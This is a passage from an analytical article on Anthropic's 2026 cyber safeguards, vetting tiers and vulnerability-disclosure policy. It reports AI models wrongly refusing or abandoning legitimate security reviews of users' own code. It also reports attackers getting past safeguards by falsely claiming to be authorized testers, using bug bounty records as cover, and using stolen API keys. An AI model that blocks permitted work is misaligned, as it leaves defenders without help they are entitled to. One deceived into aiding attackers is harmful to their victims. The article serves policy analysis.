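Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked the review against Anthropic's own numbers and found part of the criticism sound. He also pointed out that the ledger covers only open-source software. If Microsoft or Cisco quietly patches a flaw it finds in its own product, the fix doesn't appear there. This matters because companies that own the code seem to fix it much faster. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and suggests patches, used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.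 Anthropic attributed the difference largely to these businesses repairing their own software, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. So the premise that defenders gain by adopting AI early holds up fairly well for organizations with their own code and staff to repair it, but much less well for the open-source projects they also depend on.

Two of Garrity's other points can support more than one conclusion. Attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 CVEs, which he took as a sign that the danger was overstated. But private disclosure is meant to get flaws fixed before attackers use them, so the low number could also mean that it worked. By Garrity's count, the ledger's duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, and he had warned in September that other people would find and fix the same flaws while Anthropic's findings waited. If that is what happened, Anthropic deserves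 less credit for the repairs, but the software is still safer. It would also mean that Anthropic was right to expect others to catch up.

### Money, scanners and deadlines

Anthropic did not answer Poireault's request for comment, but it had already conceded the review's main point. When it launched its Cyber Mission on October 8, Anthropic (2026) wrote of Glasswing that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk." Manual review was the bottleneck. Anthropic reported the same day that it had found over 29,000 candidate flaws in open-source projects and had reviewed about 6,000 by hand.

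Anthropic's remedies mostly involve more use of Claude. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), published in August, announced a $35 million Defender Advantage Fund for open-source security, paid out in Claude credits. Credits can help people write patches faster, but they can't be used to hire someone to decide whether to accept them. Anthropic also donated $4 million directly to open-source security organizations through Glasswing, and that money could pay for staff.

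The August announcement also widened access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, through products that return only a particular result, such as a security alert or a suggested patch. Customers can't use these products to prompt the model for an exploit. This is a sensible way to direct a dual-use ability toward defense, and it reaches many more defenders than vetting every user would. Some risk remains, because a patch also shows a skilled reader where the flaw was.

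The Cyber Mission began with open-source software and critical infrastructure. For open source, Anthropic introduced OSS Scanner, a free service that periodically scans projects whose maintainers sign up. The reports are sent without human review, so they arrive sooner, but maintainers who were already short of time have to check them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. According to Poireault, Stenberg had assessed most of them by early November and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity. This is only one project, but its results are far below the 94.2 percent accuracy that Anthropic reported for findings checked by outside reviewers.

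Anthropic offered models, engineers and threat research to companies that already protect power grids, water systems and transport. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*, quotes Anthropic as admitting that these systems are hard to defend "in many ways that AI cannot fix." Repairs are especially difficult because a faulty patch can interrupt the service it was meant to protect. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*, notes that Anthropic had not explained how its partners would test fixes safely or who would pay for the computing.

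In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (November 2026), Anthropic also cut the time it waits before making a flaw public from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. It explained that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, and that it was seeing more such rediscoveries. Anthropic gave no rate and did not say who the other finders were, so they may be mostly defenders. If attackers are among them, the reasoning is sound, because keeping a flaw secret for a long time then protects nobody. But if maintainers can't work faster, shorter deadlines will make more unpatched flaws public. Anthropic promises to include a patch or workaround where it can, agree on a pace before sending a project large numbers of reports, and negotiate longer timelines for software that is hard to update. The new deadlines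 do not apply to findings that no human has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner.

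## What happens when legitimate testers ask Claude for offensive help?

The bank's tester now has Anthropic's written permission to use Claude for the job, but Claude still probably won't write the exploit. Anthropic blocks exploit development by default on the models it sells to everyone, and a contract with the bank doesn't lift the block.

Pasting in a contract wouldn't help much, because a criminal could forge one and Claude can't check it with the client. GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 both claimed to be authorized testers in 2025 and got help. If Claude accepts such claims, it will also help liars, but if it ignores them, it will treat honest testers the same as criminals. Training may help Claude notice an implausible story, but a careful liar can write the same thing an honest tester would.

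During 2026, Anthropic largely stopped trying to judge from the request whether a tester was legitimate. It now blocks the riskier kinds of work by default and allows some of them for people and organizations it has checked.

### Two kinds of blocked work

Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, a help page from July 2026, divides the work the company blocks into two categories. Prohibited uses, such as stealing data in bulk or writing ransomware, are almost always malicious and stay blocked even for users who pass the company's vetting. High-risk dual uses, such as exploiting a vulnerability or building offensive tools, have a real defensive purpose. Anthropic blocks these too, but defenders can apply for an exemption.

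The safeguards can be stricter than the policy. The policy's exception for authorized research appears to let the bank's red team write a ransomware sample for a sealed-off network, but in July the safeguards blocked ransomware code even for vetted users. By December, Anthropic's list of activities banned for all vetted users included extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data, but not ransomware. The list contains only examples, so the red team still can't be sure its sample would be allowed.

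In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, the German security researcher Van de Meer (2026) describes the safeguards he ran into in September while using Claude Opus 5.5. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so a document can trigger a block even if the user typed nothing suspicious. The conversation then switches to the older Opus 4.8, or pauses if the user has turned off automatic switching. Anthropic's examples of triggers are generating exploits, penetration testing and scanning compiled programs for vulnerabilities, but searching source code for them is supposed to keep working.

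The last distinction works as a rough substitute for checking ownership, because people who have a program's source code are often its developers, while anyone can get the compiled version. The distinction works less well for open-source software, whose source code anyone, including attackers, can get.

Users can at least see when these safeguards take effect. In June, Anthropic apologized for using invisible safeguards for another kind of request on its Fable 5 model and switched to the visible fallback it already used for cyber requests. In a statement quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), the company explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it for gaps, whereas an invisible one can target requests more narrowly and produce very few false positives. By that reasoning, some of the false positives in security work result from making the blocks visible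 to users.

### The Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic began in the spring with a form where blocked users could describe their work and ask for an exemption. By July it had a program with a single level of access and aimed to decide on applications within two business days. When van de Meer applied in September, he had to show official photo ID, describe his work and supply evidence that anyone could check. He gave his blog and public profiles, and got access.

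On October 6, Anthropic merged this program with the restricted access it had given organizations through Project Glasswing (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The merged program has three tiers, all of which include Mythos-class models. The table gives the terms as of December 2026, from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* help page.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
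|---|---|---|---|
| Work permitted | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported vulnerabilities are real | Authorized penetration testing, red teaming, developing exploits and offensive tools | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations only | Organizations only |
| User limit | None by default; an individual's access covers one person | 75 | 25 |
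| Main evidence | Identity or business verification, description of the work | Also proof of a security program or a testing firm's credentials | Also authorization to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Review target | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

The help the bank's tester can get depends on the employer. A freelancer who applies as an individual can get only Defense Access, which does not include penetration testing. An established testing firm can apply for Red Team Access with one credential in its own name, such as a recognized accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such a credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent test report, contract or client reference.

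Even then, the firm can't yet use Claude to test the bank. By default, approval covers only work on an organization's own code and systems, plus independent bug bounty research. Work for clients needs a second approval, which takes about a week. The firm's staff must run Claude themselves and review the results, and the bank receives only the finished report.

None of these steps proves that the bank has agreed to a particular attack. In-house and government red teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but they do so in their application, before most of the tests take place. Anthropic checks whether the applicant is the sort of organization that normally gets permission, rather than whether it has permission for each attack. This is much easier to check and usually informative, but a vetted tester can still attack a system it has no permission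 to test.

Anthropic therefore also requires members to let it retain their data, so that it can look for misuse across more than one request. Organizations that already have a data retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can keep it, but only for internal use. A firm that tests clients' systems would apparently have to let Anthropic store records of those clients' weaknesses, which some clients will refuse. Anthropic plans to let eligible organizations keep the data in cloud storage they control, but has not yet made that option generally available.

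An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page also described "a more cautious approach" to organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Anthropic saw a higher risk that they would pass the abilities on or put them to other uses. The December version doesn't contain this passage. Anthropic may have dropped the rule or just stopped publishing it.

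*Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, describes Specialized Access as the tier with the fewest restrictions, for a small group authorized to test systems such as power grids and flight systems. Existing Glasswing members move into it. The US government takes part in reviewing every application, so a company that tests a European power grid may need a review involving the US government before it can get this level of access.

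### What the blocks cost

Complaints began almost as soon as the blocks did. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported on April 6 that a researcher had tried to resume several exploit development sessions in Claude Code and got the same error each time. Earlier messages that triggered the safeguards could also block a simple follow-up, so researchers had to start over. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026) describes a block later that month, after its writer asked Claude Code for interesting patterns in the new settings for git hooks, which are scripts that the programming tool Git runs automatically.

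The Register found over 30 complaints on Claude Code's GitHub page that April about mistaken policy blocks, after the release of Opus 4.7, according to SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*. One was about teaching material for a cybersecurity lab. Another came from a user whose approved exemption didn't work when software called the model directly. But some complaints, such as those about structural biology, had nothing to do with hacking. The count also can't give an error rate, because it leaves out requests that went through and blocked users who never complained.

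A different dispute arose over Fable 5 in June. CyberScoop reported that the US Commerce Department had imposed export controls on the model after Amazon and another security researcher reportedly got past its restrictions within days of release. Anthropic then shut off the affected models for all users. Dozens of security leaders objected, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, told Axios that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research." Stamos was criticizing the government rather than Anthropic's own blocks, but the episode helps explain why Anthropic might prefer to block too much, since defenders can lose a model altogether if officials judge its safeguards too weak.

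Other objections concerned the companies' restrictions. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote that his team had asked Claude Code with Fable 5 and OpenAI's coding agent for a security review of its own open-source project. One stopped early and the other tried to switch to a less capable model. Ng compared this with what happened to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after an accidental cyberattack from OpenAI. Closed models failed to help the company defend itself, so it used the open-weight model GLM 5.2.

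OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* summarized a July TechCrunch report that the limits were hindering network defenders as well as researchers who develop attacks. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) described researchers leaving American models for open ones, some of them Chinese, and said this was bad for security in general. *The safety penalty*, by Cisco's threat research group Talos, warned that security teams can't let such blocks interrupt their core work. It advised organizations to track how often models refuse them. If enough of them published the results, the public would have better evidence than counts of complaints.

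The angriest account is techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), the original November post by the engineer who turned to GLM 5.3 to fix his own project after Claude Code stopped. He objected to the block and also to the exemption process, which would require him to hand over identification, give up any data retention exemption and wait several business days for a decision that might be a refusal. The post collected over 500 points on the discussion site Hacker News, according to Cornelißen.

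The post mixes two different problems. The engineer had asked for easy security improvements to his own code, and Anthropic had listed "finding vulnerabilities in your own source code" among the things anyone could do without joining the program. If he was doing only that when he was blocked, the block was an error that Anthropic could fix without changing any rule. But on other occasions he wanted to know whether attackers could adapt published exploit code for use against his services. Anthropic blocks that on purpose, so a more accurate classifier would block it more reliably.

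Anthropic acknowledged the errors. In June it called making safeguards both strong and precise enough a major challenge, and it planned to expand vetted access in the meantime. In July it wrote that it expected to wrongly decline some eligible applicants and that approved users might still be blocked. In October it was working to reduce false positives in secure coding, but it also said its general models had safeguards that "block most cyber work." Van de Meer, who lost time to a false alarm while tracing a software crash, agreed with the approach and wrote that he would have worried more if there had been no barrier.

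### Would attackers just use another model?

The engineer's main argument was that criminals don't apply for permission because they can use open models with the safeguards removed. Saxe (2026) builds on this argument in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*. Saxe argues that open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, and that attackers can strip out their safety training and train them further for attacks. Defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check software before releasing it. They also have a strong reason to adopt new tools quickly because they are currently losing, whereas a skilled team of attackers can already break into any organization it wants. Saxe concludes that companies should make their best cyber abilities widely available and rely on monitoring and a rapid response to abuse instead of blocks.

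Some tests support the claim about open models. SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* compared models on security reviews of a finance app and a voting app. A small open model running on a Mac laptop produced about as many findings as Claude Opus 4.6, but only with carefully designed supporting software. The similar number doesn't mean the findings were equally good. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) reports that a company in Prague reproduced the few Mythos abilities that outsiders could verify, using a much smaller and cheaper model with better software around it.

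But Saxe also argues that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because dedicated teams watch for them and block them. Several of the actors in Anthropic's September report did rely on Claude, including the Russian-linked espionage group. They evidently thought it was worth the risk of discovery. Monitoring did catch them, which supports Saxe's argument. But one of the ShinyHunters affiliates took over a victim's cloud systems in only about three hours, so a response would have to be very fast to prevent an attack like that.

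It is also hard to show both that blocks fail to stop attackers and that they seriously harm defenders. If open models are nearly as good as Claude, blocks don't stop attackers, but they don't deprive defenders of much either, and the engineer did get his bug fixed. If Claude is much better, blocks seriously harm defenders but also deny attackers something valuable. Saxe's best reply is that adoption speed matters more than ability. A criminal who lives off break-ins will take the trouble to set up an open model, while a developer with half an hour for security may give up after the first block. That seems right to me for small companies, and it makes false positives in routine code review more damaging than their technical importance suggests.

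### Who counts as a defender?

The October tiers gave independent researchers stronger models but narrower permissions. Under the single-level program, van de Meer could apply from a private account for basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work. An individual who applies now gets Mythos but can't get approval to develop exploits. This is a real loss for bug bounty hunters, who may need an exploit to convince a company that a flaw is serious.

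Larger companies can meet the requirements for Red Team Access more easily. The program calls for background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic, which a big bank probably has already and a two-person firm may not. Security vendors have been admitted, including Cycode, which sells tools for securing software development and announced its admission in the summer. Anthropic's free scans of open-source projects give people outside the program some of the missing help, but only with finding flaws in code they maintain, not with testing a client's defenses.

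Anthropic makes the final decision in the lower two tiers. It can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, which helps if they forgot a document but not if they disagree with Anthropic about what counts as defense. In October, Anthropic also listed among its criteria an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access. A competent, honest firm could fail either criterion because of where it is based.

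### The extortionist with bug bounties

A good record is weak evidence that someone is a legitimate tester. Anthropic reported that one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have received legitimate payments of $2,000 and $5,000 through HackerOne, a platform that runs bug bounties for companies. The money came from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. The attacker also appeared to collect other people's bounty submissions to learn about targets.

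The attacker may have invented the payments, since Anthropic attributed the claim to the attacker and did not say it had confirmed it. But the story is plausible. Companies pay bounties for useful reports, so a payment shows that the researcher found a real flaw, but not what the researcher did with the next one. The attacker may even have had the companies' permission for those two reports, but that permission would have covered only what the bounty rules allowed.

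Anthropic accepts bug bounty profiles as evidence in applications for Defense Access, so this attacker might have looked like a good candidate. The identity check would have been a bigger obstacle. Few extortionists want to give their passport and a live selfie to a company that keeps their logs and shares intelligence with the authorities. The check can't reveal what applicants intend, but it makes lying about it riskier.

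That deterrent fails if the attacker uses someone else's account, as GTG-50029 did for a month with stolen API keys. Vetted accounts are especially worth stealing because Anthropic blocks less of what they do. Members of the program must therefore use multi-factor authentication and replace API keys at least every seven days, and from December 15 Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. These rules make theft harder, but they don't stop an approved member from turning to crime under their own name, in which case Anthropic can rely only on the logs.
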